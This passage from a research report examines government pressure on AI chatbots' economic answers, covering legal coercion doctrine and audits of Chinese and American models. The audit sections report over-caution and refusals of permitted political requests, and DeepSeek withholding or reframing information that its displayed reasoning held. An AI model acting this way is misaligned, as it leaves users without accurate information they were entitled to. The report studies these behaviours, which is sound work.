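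The budget director's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles, and to write contracts that let the agency terminate if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies may also ask for the system prompts that govern how a model handles contradictory information, and for any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's regulations. A company that had adjusted its model for Chinese regulators would therefore have to disclose this if an agency asked. The memo does not list changes requested by federal officials among the information agencies may ask for.

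Enforcement looks fairly weak so far. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its light scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. A standard contract clause that the GSA proposed in 2026 would be stricter. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the March draft asked contractors for commercial efforts to ensure compliance, while the June draft required them to ensure it. The June draft also requires the government to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

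The Brennan Center (2025), a legal think tank, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. This could happen if companies sell the government the same model they sell everyone else, because a change made to keep a federal contract would then reach the public. Trump also urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). However, under the order, the government should be hesitant to regulate private-market models, and vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts. If the order does affect answers about economics, the most likely cause is a vendor guessing what an agency would find partisan, perhaps about tariffs.

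In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. According to The Wire, Gemini said yes but was evasive about Trump and Ukraine's President Zelenskyy. Within 12 hours, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, said on X that the answer violated the country's IT rules and several provisions of criminal law, but he did not explain how. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini was not always reliable on politics.

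On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory asking platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. ISAS (2024), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, reports that the ministry revoked this on 15 March and returned to self-regulation. The permission requirement would have given India something like China's registration system. In the same month Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections in India. Google had announced limits on election questions in December 2023, before Chandrasekhar's complaint, so the complaint can't fully explain the change.

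In July 2025 a court in Ankara, Turkey, issued a binding order restricting access to about 50 specific posts by Grok on X, after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. Some of the posts were crude abuse, and Grok also malfunctioned in English that week, calling itself "MechaHitler". None of the reported grounds for the order was economic.

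The closest Russian case is from 2023, when Sergei Mironov, who leads a party in parliament, asked prosecutors to examine an image generator made by the bank Sber, which he accused of creating a negative image of Russia. This case is weaker because it was one politician's complaint about pictures, and the state already controlled Sber.

### Attacks on private economic analysis

American officials have put more direct pressure on companies over economic information, but the targets were a retailer and a bank. In April 2025 the news site Punchbowl reported that Amazon would soon show customers how much tariffs added to each price. The White House press secretary called this "a hostile and political act", and Trump phoned Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. Amazon said the same day that a team at its discount store, Amazon Haul, had considered the idea, but the company had never approved it and would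 not do it. Trump then praised Bezos for solving the problem quickly.

This was informal pressure and may have been coercion, but the public does not know whether Trump threatened anything on the phone. The call may not have changed anything, since Amazon may never have intended to show tariff costs on its main site. But shoppers did not get the information, and Amazon, which sells cloud services to the government, had an obvious reason to end the argument. An AI provider that received a similar call about its chatbot would have a similar reason.

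Trump's attack on Goldman Sachs in August 2025 had less effect. The bank's economists, led by Jan Hatzius, had estimated that American consumers had borne 22% of the cost of the new tariffs by June and might bear 67% by October. Trump wrote that the bank's chief executive, David Solomon, should find a new economist or concentrate on his hobby as a DJ. The next day David Mericle, one of the bank's economists, defended the research on television.

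Trump's call for Goldman to replace its economist went beyond rebuttal, especially since he appoints the bank's regulators and had dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics eleven days earlier. It was an attempt at intimidation but not clearly coercion, because he named no penalty and Goldman stood by its estimate.

The White House responded to a report by Citrini Research with ordinary rebuttal. In February 2026 this small firm published a scenario for 2028 in which AI replaces many workers, consumer spending collapses and share prices fall. The report unsettled the stock market the next day. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called it "science fiction", according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*. He argued that AI will either raise production, income and spending together or fail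 to deliver on its promise, according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*.

Yared's argument rests on the accounting rule that whatever firms produce and sell becomes somebody's income, so a large rise in output can't leave the country as a whole with less. This is a fair challenge to the scenario, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the extra income might go mainly to the owners of AI companies, who would probably spend a smaller share of it than the workers who lost their wages. A chatbot asked about the report could give both sides in three sentences. Yared did not threaten anyone or ask for anything to be withdrawn.

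Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, told CNBC in May 2026 that current data gave no sign that anyone was losing a job because of AI. *White House Says AI Has Not Yet Taken Jobs* (Lee, 2026) reports this claim alongside layoffs at several technology companies, including about 4,000 at the payments company Block, whose finance chief had told staff that AI would let smaller teams automate more work. Hassett's claim is part of an official narrative that chatbots should be free to question, but there is no sign that anyone has tried to stop them from doing so.

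### Leverage used for other purposes

The harshest American action against an AI company in 2026 arose from a contract dispute over military use, not from a model's economic answers. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. In February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a step that Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, describe as unprecedented for an American company. In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked enforcement of Trump's directive. Trump had also called the company "woke", but that was not the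 subject of the contract dispute.

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company complied by disabling them for every customer. Miami Herald's *Trump's feud with AI company Anthropic keeps heating up* reports that the government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be that a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards could help cyberattackers. It disputed that the finding justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

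The White House also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of its next model to government-approved users. Semafor's brief report doesn't give a reason for the request or mention what the model would say about the economy. It describes the request alongside the restrictions on Anthropic and a new order for nominally voluntary reviews of new models, which suggests a security purpose.

These disputes show how much a company can lose, but they are not evidence of economic censorship. A provider that has seen the government halt a competitor's main product within days will listen carefully when an official calls about something else.

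### Persuasion and coercion in American law

American officials may criticize what a company publishes and try to persuade it to change its mind, but they may not use threats of government action to suppress speech protected by the First Amendment. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion mostly by using principles from three Supreme Court cases.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or fine anyone, but it mentioned in its notices that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books but did not sue. The publishers did, and the US Supreme Court held that the commission's actions were unconstitutional censorship, even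 though the distributor had technically been free to ignore the notices.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the NRA, she suggested to the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Vullo violated the First Amendment if the allegations were true. It used four considerations developed by lower courts, none of which is decisive alone: the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

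*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to get a court to rule on whether government pressure is lawful. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued over the Biden administration's requests that platforms remove posts, including posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, because the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause future restrictions on their posts.

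Under these rules, Bailey's letters to the AI companies look open to legal challenge. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar, told Platformer in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that Bailey is not entitled to use his consumer law enforcement power to change how chatbots rank Trump. Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, said such letters can work without a court case, because companies often prefer to appease politicians and may be embarrassed by the internal documents the letters turn up.

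### A phone call about job figures

Suppose the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that American employers added 60,000 jobs last month, while a payroll company estimates from its clients' records that employers cut 30,000. A chatbot gives both numbers and their sources. An official then calls the chatbot's provider and asks it to use only official job figures.

If the official explains that the payroll company's clients are unusually small firms, and sends a paper showing that the company's estimates have often been wrong, this is persuasion. Taking the advice may improve the provider's chatbot, though it would usually be better for the chatbot to keep the private estimate and add the criticism.

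If the official adds that the provider's federal contract is up for renewal and that senior officials are unhappy, the call is probably coercive, because the official has power over the company and has linked that power to the answer. A polite tone would not change this, since Rhode Island's commission thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and its conduct was still coercive.

The hardest case to judge is a friendly request from an official who oversees AI contracts but does not mention them or any other consequence of refusing. A court would have to ask how a reasonable company would understand the request, and the answer could depend on what had happened to other companies that year. Without more evidence, many judges would probably call the request lawful persuasion.

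The US government can tell the supplier of the chatbot it runs on America.gov to use only official figures there, because the chatbot's answers are the government's own speech. It has much less freedom to make a contract depend on what the supplier's public chatbot says. In a 2013 case about funding for AIDS programmes, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not use a grant to control what recipients said outside the programme.

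Even a clearly unlawful call would be difficult to challenge. The provider could sue, but it might decide that one private estimate is not worth a lawsuit. The payroll company is in much the same position as the publishers in *Bantam Books*, since the official is trying to suppress its work through somebody else. It would first have to learn about the call and then, because of *Murthy*, show that the call was the reason the chatbot dropped its estimate and that a court order would help. If the provider said it had changed the answer to improve accuracy, the payroll company would need internal emails or a witness to show otherwise. A user who never saw the private estimate would have an even weaker case.

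The law on chatbots is also unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. If other courts agreed, a provider's own free-speech claim would be weaker, but the law would still protect the payroll company's published estimate and the public's interest in receiving it. Damages are uncertain because an appeals court granted Vullo immunity from them in 2025, even after the Supreme Court's ruling.

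### The same call in India and Turkey

India's constitution protects free speech but allows "reasonable restrictions" on listed grounds, which include public order and the security of the state but not embarrassment over economic figures. In 2023 the government changed its IT rules to let an official fact-checking unit label online claims about government business as false. A platform that left such claims up risked losing its legal immunity. The unit could easily have applied that label to a private estimate of unemployment. The Supreme Court suspended the unit in March 2024, and the Bombay High Court struck the rule down that September.

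Indian courts can protect economic criticism, but only citizens hold the free-speech guarantee. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on that guarantee to challenge the government's system for ordering content removed. Google or OpenAI would face the same difficulty if an Indian official pressed them over job figures, so an Indian economist or user might have to bring the case. A minister can also frighten a company before any court hears the case by announcing within hours, as Chandrasekhar did, that an answer breaks criminal law.

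A provider in Turkey would have less protection. The Turkish constitution guarantees free expression and the country is party to the European Convention on Human Rights, but authorities can block websites quickly and prosecutors can use broad speech offences. A 2022 law sets a prison term of up to three years for spreading false information about security, public order or public health with the aim of causing fear or panic. The law does not mention the economy, but a prosecutor could claim that an alarming jobs figure threatens public order. TurkStat has already complained to prosecutors about a rival statistic from ENAG.

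Turkish courts sometimes overrule the authorities. In December 2019 the Constitutional Court found that blocking Wikipedia had violated freedom of expression. By then the site had been blocked for more than two and a half years.

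## What tests of deployed chatbots have found

Secret pressure on an AI provider may leave no documents, but anyone can question its chatbot and examine the answers. Researchers do this in *audits*, where they ask a system a fixed set of questions and score its answers. Audits have found that Chinese models refuse many questions about Chinese politics that American models answer, and that models from both countries are more likely to echo the Chinese government's wording when the user writes in Chinese. Audits have found much less about economics, mainly because few of the questions are about it.

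### Economic questions in three languages

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and reported separate results for economic questions. An OpenAI model turned each of 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into an open-ended question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about a factory laying off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. Both models answered every question in English, Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong).

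Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five features of Chinese state propaganda: agreement with official ideology, selective use of information, emotional symbols, avoidance of criticism, and slogans. An answer that scored 1 or more on any feature counted as propaganda. A single official phrase could be enough, so the labeled answers range from those with one slogan to those that are propaganda throughout.

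| Language of the question | DeepSeek-R1, economy and finance | o3-mini-high, economy and finance | DeepSeek-R1, all topics | o3-mini-high, all topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified Chinese | 7.84% | 9.80% | 6.83% | 4.83% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.94% | 0% | 2.42% | 1.58% |
| English | 0% | 0% | 0.08% | 0.17% |

Only about 102 of the questions concerned the economy and finance, so the Simplified Chinese percentages amount to 8 answers from DeepSeek and 10 from the American model, o3-mini-high. A difference of two answers is too small to rank the models. If these questions are representative of economic questions in general, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 5% to 17% for o3-mini-high.

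GPT-4o also mislabelled some answers. One human annotator checked 60 answers from each model and agreed with 80% of the propaganda labels on DeepSeek's answers and 87% of those on o3-mini-high's. At those rates, one or two of the economic labels for each model would be wrong. These percentages are rough, because Huang and colleagues describe a check of 30 labelled answers per model, but their agreement figures are only consistent with 15.

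The published example of a labelled economic answer comes from o3-mini-high, the American model. The question was about what happens when a central government changes how it shares money with local governments, and did not mention China. The Simplified Chinese answer used mainland official phrases such as "obey the national strategy" and called local resistance a "mid-level blockage". The Traditional Chinese answer included a warning that local governments would lose autonomy. The Simplified Chinese answer is a mild kind of reframing because it makes the central government's side sound natural without getting any economic fact wrong.

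Four of the five researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs, and the fifth is at Taiwan's National Defense University. The news stories came from the lab's platform for tracking online trolls. Taiwan is a major target of Chinese propaganda, so the researchers know its vocabulary well but may also be too quick to see it. Their economic result is more credible because it doesn't make the American model look good.

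A simpler explanation for this result than a government order to either company is that both models picked up official phrases from the Simplified Chinese text in their training data. China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so OpenAI has no Chinese licence to protect, yet its model gave ten propaganda-labelled economic answers in Simplified Chinese, about as many as DeepSeek. An order to DeepSeek would not explain OpenAI's answers. DeepSeek may still have received instructions about the economy, but this result is not evidence that it did.

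The models differed as one might expect on one measure. GPT-4o labelled four of DeepSeek's economic answers in Simplified Chinese, and three in Traditional Chinese, as unfairly negative about the United States, but none of o3-mini-high's answers on any topic. This may resemble the way Russian state television blamed foreigners for economic trouble, but the evidence is again only a few answers.

The test could not show whether the models would repeat a disputed official figure or omit rival estimates, because none of its questions named a country, so none covered China's growth rate. Both models also date from early 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

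### Refusals on Chinese politics

The gap between Chinese and American models is much larger on politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused at very different rates, with BaiChuan refusing 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

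Chinese models seem to refuse more than American ones because of the particular subjects they are asked about, rather than because they are less capable or more timid. When Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as China's charity law and the 1911 revolution, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, and most of the models gave answers of similar length. Asking in English instead of Chinese lowered refusals somewhat, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models.

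Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause, though they stress that their comparison cannot prove it. The version of ChatGLM they tested was released before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused to answer far less often than the other Chinese models. This fits their suspicion, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, which may have made its developers more willing to let it answer.

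These refusal rates can't be assumed to hold for economic questions, because Pan and Xu's published list of questions includes none on growth, unemployment, inflation or debt. The nearest ones are about the Great Leap Forward, the famine that followed it, a dispute over Xinjiang cotton and a UN poverty expert's visit to China. One is about official statistics, but these are radiation readings that led to protests in 2011.

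Refusals also varied greatly by subject, with Chinese models refusing most often on democratic movements and rarely on leaders, policies and historical events. They may answer a request for last year's growth rate as readily as a question about the charity law, but refuse a question about whether officials invented the rate nearly as often as one about a dissident. Without tests of both kinds of question, it is unclear whether DeepSeek refuses 36% of questions about the Chinese economy or almost none.

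Counting refusals also misses false answers. Pan and Xu classed about 22% of DeepSeek's answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Models also invent things when they lack information, so a false answer is weaker evidence of censorship than a refusal. But it can do more harm, because a user who doesn't know who Liu was has no reason to look further, and an invented growth rate would be even harder to spot.

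### Changing only the country

Chinese and American models differ in their training data, size and purpose, so a difference in their answers can have many causes. A *country swap* reduces this problem because researchers ask the same model the same question about different countries. Liu and colleagues used one in September 2026 to test ten models. They wrote requests as if from an ordinary citizen and changed only the cities and the name of the government. One set concerned a pension reform in Chengdu and Xi'an, in Paris and Toulouse, and in two invented towns.

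The four main Chinese models refused 86% of English-language requests about China, 24% of those about other countries and 29% of those about invented places. A model that avoided political requests in general would have refused all three kinds at similar rates. Changing the country in a request can't show why the models refuse more requests about China, because regulation, training data and a company's own caution could each produce the same pattern.

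Liu and colleagues also compared requests for help organizing a lawful, peaceful activity, such as a petition or a strike, with requests for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. Averaged over all the places, the Chinese models refused 60% of the organizing requests and 33% of the solo requests. They refused 54% of requests for help organizing people in support of the government, which fits King and colleagues' finding that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

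But the models also refused 42% of solo requests that opposed the government, which is the over-restriction that Liu and colleagues had expected. The models didn't refuse because they mistook criticism for organizing. When asked in Chinese to classify the same requests, three of the four correctly described 95% of the solo ones as not organizing anyone.

The refusal rate of ByteDance's model, Doubao, was 49 percentage points higher for organizing requests than for solo ones. DeepSeek refused the two kinds about equally, but it refused 90% of requests about China and only 11% of those about other countries. A user who wants to criticize the Chinese economy without organizing anyone might therefore get much less help from DeepSeek than research on social media censorship would suggest.

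This test comes closer to economics than Pan and Xu's. Six of its 18 topics concern economic or labour policy: the minimum wage, pensions, union rules, house prices, taxes, and benefits for gig workers. Some of the solo requests were for an opinion piece that cited official statistics. However, the main results pool these topics with elections and civil liberties. Helping someone argue against a tax reform also differs from telling them how fast the economy is growing.

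In Chinese, the difference in outright refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 percentage points to 18. But 23% of the answers to political requests now sent the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted these answers as failures to help, the difference in Chinese was 32 points rather than 18.

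Kimi, another of the Chinese models, did something similar in English. It gave a user a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but told a user in a Chinese city to express opinions through official channels. The economic equivalent would be a chatbot that answers every question about hidden unemployment by recommending the National Bureau of Statistics website, which a user could easily take for ordinary advice.

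### American models and over-caution

American models also treat some governments more gently than others. In Liu and colleagues' test, the four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of those about other countries or invented places.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, found a similar pattern across more countries. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from six companies, of which only DeepSeek is Chinese. It asked for flyers and poems that criticized governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that allow such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to the user.

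Refusals from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 mentioned danger to individuals, while those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Some models' refusals cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but the same models wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that a model's stated reason does not reliably explain why it refused, and it could not determine the cause of the gap.

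Over-caution is a plausible explanation. A protest flyer against the king of Thailand could send someone to prison, while a flyer against King Charles almost certainly would not. A model trained to avoid putting people at risk may therefore refuse to write the Thai flyer more often, even if Thailand's government never contacted the company that made it. Consistent with this explanation, when the models advised against protesting a restrictive government, they often cited safety and legal risks instead of praising that government.

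This is still a kind of state influence, since the danger exists only because the state punishes its critics. But the company is trying to protect users rather than please a government, and it could fix the problem by warning users of the risk and then helping them.

Concern for users explains the Chinese models' refusals less well. In Liu and colleagues' test, these models refused 24% of solo requests that supported the government, although praising a pension reform rarely gets users into trouble. A company worried about its own position has more reason than one worried about its users to avoid the whole subject. Over-cautious models can also refuse harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong.

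Over-caution and state influence should be easier to tell apart when the questions are about economic facts. A user in Sydney takes no risk by learning that Rhodium's estimate of Chinese growth is far below the official one. If a model left out such estimates only for countries that punish critics, concern for the user's safety would be a poor explanation. A model might reasonably be cautious about investment advice or rumours of a bank failure, but it should be equally cautious about every country.

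### Comparing reasoning with answers

Some models display their reasoning before they answer, which can show whether they left out information they had. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* used this feature to test DeepSeek-R1 on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, the model reasoned about the topic but gave an answer with none of the topic's key words.

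The archive supplied 59 topics on the economy, business and labour. Censorship was most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history, and the researchers detected none for the environment or technology. The economic group is in neither list, which suggests its censorship rate was in between.

A further test compared the answers of DeepSeek's R1 model with those its reasoning seemed to lead to. The researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers on public health, social issues and the environment matched the expected ones significantly less closely than its answers on harmless topics did. Its answers on economic topics showed no significant drop. This is mild evidence against heavy rewriting of economic answers, though the comparison used only 20 harmless topics.

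This method is weak because V3 may have treated the reasoning as a draft to comment on. The words that appeared in V3's replies but not in R1's included "review", "suggestion" and "improve", which fit that explanation. They also included "data", "objective" and "transparency", which the researchers took as a sign that DeepSeek avoids analysis and accountability, but many of the missing words may come from the test itself. The 72 answers that dropped the topic entirely are better evidence.

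### Official statistics and deleted answers

The test closest to a dispute over an economic statistic was about earthquake deaths. In early 2025 the China Media Project asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese how many schoolchildren had died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. The answer contained praise for the government's rescue work but no number. It also included assurances that officials had compiled their statistics with "scientific rigor" and that the figures were available through official channels.

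DeepSeek's displayed reasoning included the official estimate of about 5,000 victims and international groups' belief that the toll was much higher. It also referred to the need to avoid unsubstantiated information and negative comments about the government. The answer therefore combined reframing with suppression, and presented official statistics as reliable when the model could have described them as disputed. When asked in English, DeepSeek cited Western sources and discussed criticism of the government.

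A chatbot asked about youth unemployment could respond in the same way, praising the government's job programmes and saying that the statistics bureau uses rigorous methods. But DeepSeek may speak more freely about unemployment than about the earthquake figures, which are unusually sensitive because they point to corruption in school construction and because the authorities jailed an activist who tried to publicize the number of dead children.

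The China Media Project also tested a version of DeepSeek that outside programmers had modified to remove censorship. When asked in Chinese about the death toll, it still looked only for official Chinese data. In English, it said that 50% to 60% of people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese, then raised doubts about how pollsters had arrived at the figure. It raised no such doubts when it gave a percentage for people in the UK who identify as Scottish. Comparing the two answers is more informative than looking at the Taiwan answer alone, because it shows whether the chatbot treats similar statistics differently. However, the researchers asked only a few questions, and the version they ran on their own computers was smaller than the one in DeepSeek's app.

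Testers can see what a chatbot has withheld by reading its displayed reasoning or by watching an output filter delete it. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by suggesting a change of topic, and the whole conversation then vanished from the user's history. DeepSeek's official app also has filters. An audit conducted through the developers' interface can miss these deletions because the filter may be part of the app.

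None of these studies describes the live deletion of an economic answer. If a chatbot wrote that private economists put China's growth at 2.8% and the sentence then disappeared, a screen recording would show that the model generated the estimate and that separate software removed it, but not who asked for the filter.

### From refusal to reframing

Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean less censorship. For *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested nine open-weight models that can describe images. They showed the models pictures of politically sensitive subjects or asked about the subjects by name, and collected 21,708 answers. Two AI judges decided separately whether an answer was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's narrative. One answer that advanced the narrative described the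 tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade.

Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Refused | Advanced the official narrative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The last column suggests that Qwen had become less open, although a count of refusals would suggest the opposite. The newer behaviour is also harder for users to notice.

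The trend has other possible causes. The newer models are somewhat larger, and Qwen3.5 has a different architecture. The typical answer also became about four times as long, which left more room for a phrase that a judge would count. A longer answer that includes both the facts and an official euphemism may leave the user better informed than a short refusal. The trend also comes from one company, so it does not show what others in the industry are doing.

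Reframing is also hard to measure. Three human experts often disagreed about which answers advanced the official narrative, and the AI judges missed more than half of those that at least two of the experts identified. Keyword searches found 73% of refusals but less than 5% of reframed answers.

As in the study by Huang and colleagues, the language of the question affected the answers of models from both countries. Asking in Chinese raised the share of answers that advanced the official narrative from 7% to 19% for the Chinese models, and from 2% to 6% for the two non-Chinese ones.

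None of the ten subject areas was economic. If economic answers changed in the same way, an older model might refuse to discuss layoffs, while a newer one would write several paragraphs about "personnel optimization", the term that Chinese propaganda officials prefer. This is worth testing because a company whose model refused economic questions would lose customers.

### What each kind of test misses

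Counting a chatbot's refusals does not measure what it says when it answers. A chatbot asked about China's growth in 2024 would be counted as answering normally whether it gave only the official figure of 5%, added that wise policies had kept the economy on a steady course, or gave a false number.

Scoring the answer can catch more, but it requires knowing what a good answer would contain. Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to look for slogans, one-sided praise and heavy reliance on official sources. An answer of just "5%" has no slogans or praise, and GPT-4o would need Rhodium's estimate to detect that anything was missing. The same instructions could also lead GPT-4o to penalize a chatbot for accurately reporting good news about China. Using one AI model to judge another is also risky because both may have been trained on the same censored text.

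Journalists' spot checks have different strengths. Reporters can test the app that people use, ask about yesterday's statistics, and notice an odd answer that no scoring system was designed to catch. But with so few answers, they can mistake chance variation for a pattern. Suppose a chatbot mentions Rhodium's estimate in 70% of its answers about Chinese growth, whatever the language. A reporter who asks once in English and once in Chinese has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing the estimate only in English. If ten reporters try this, the chance that at least one of them gets this result is about 91%, and that reporter is the most likely to publish. Pan and Xu guard against this problem with 100 repetitions.

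In most of the larger audits, by contrast, researchers tested models through developer interfaces or ran the models themselves, which usually leaves out the finished product's web search and filters. This omission matters most for questions about recent figures, such as last month's inflation.

The studies also contain very little about the economy:

| Study | Economic content | Result for economics |
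| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | About 102 general questions, no country named | In Simplified Chinese, 8 DeepSeek answers and 10 from the American model labelled propaganda |
| *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* | 59 censored topics on the economy, business and labour | No significant difference from harmless topics in how closely answers matched the reasoning |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 of 18 topics on economic or labour policy | Pooled with other topics |
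| Pan and Xu | No questions on growth, jobs, prices or debt | None |
| Yang and colleagues | None | None |
| Oversight Board | Criticism of governments and leaders in general | None |
| China Media Project | None, but one question about a disputed official death toll | None |

None of these studies asked a chatbot for an official economic figure and checked whether it mentioned a credible rival estimate. The reporters who questioned America.gov came closer by asking about grocery prices and inflation, but they asked only a few questions of one government's own chatbot.

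The gap probably has two practical causes. Researchers often take their questions from lists of topics that censors have blocked, which focus on protests, dissidents and ethnic conflict. Answers about the economy are also harder to score. A chatbot that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is clearly wrong, but economists disagree about how fast China is growing, so a fair test has to judge whether an answer describes that disagreement properly.

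## How state media in the training data changes answers

A government that fills the web with its own account and removes competing ones can influence a chatbot without contacting its provider, because developers train models on text from the web. Suppose 2,000 Velnian web pages give inflation as 9% and 40 mention the university's estimate of 24%. A model trained on these pages will probably learn the 9% figure much better. Even if all 2,000 pages copy one press release, a model that learns by predicting text does not automatically treat them as one source.

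State outlets also tend to be free to read, while some independent newspapers charge readers or, like the New York Times, are suing AI companies for using their articles. In six linked studies, Waight and colleagues tested whether state media reaches models this way and whether it changes their answers. The first five studies concern China, and the last covers 37 other countries. The studies provide strong evidence about political answers but very little about economic ones.

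### State text in the training data

The first study looked for Chinese state text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. Waight and colleagues compared these documents with *state-coordinated media*, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected for publication. Their comparison set had about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. A web page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs and judged that at least 85% involved copying, even among pairs just above the match threshold.

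About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather, used as a control, matched at about the overall rate.

The paper also reports that matches with state text were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, a figure repeated in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). But for this comparison, the researchers identified state text by its wording and Wikipedia pages by their web address. When they searched for Wikipedia text by its wording too, the ratio fell to about 12.

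A page can match a state article without its author having copied it, because Chinese officials use many stock phrases and anyone who writes about a party congress may repeat them. Only about 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still keep most of the matching pages. The most frequent sources also included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. The first study is therefore better evidence that official wording has spread across the Chinese web than that models learn directly from state newspapers.

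OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorized. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text, then asked five commercial models to complete each phrase from its first half. The models came close to the original wording for 3% to 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as for the ordinary ones. Predictable wording probably doesn't explain this result, because the state phrases had more possible endings in CulturaX than the ordinary phrases did. The models also completed 37 three-sentence passages from scripted news, which is hard to explain unless the articles, or copies of them, were in the training data.

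### Training a model on scripted news

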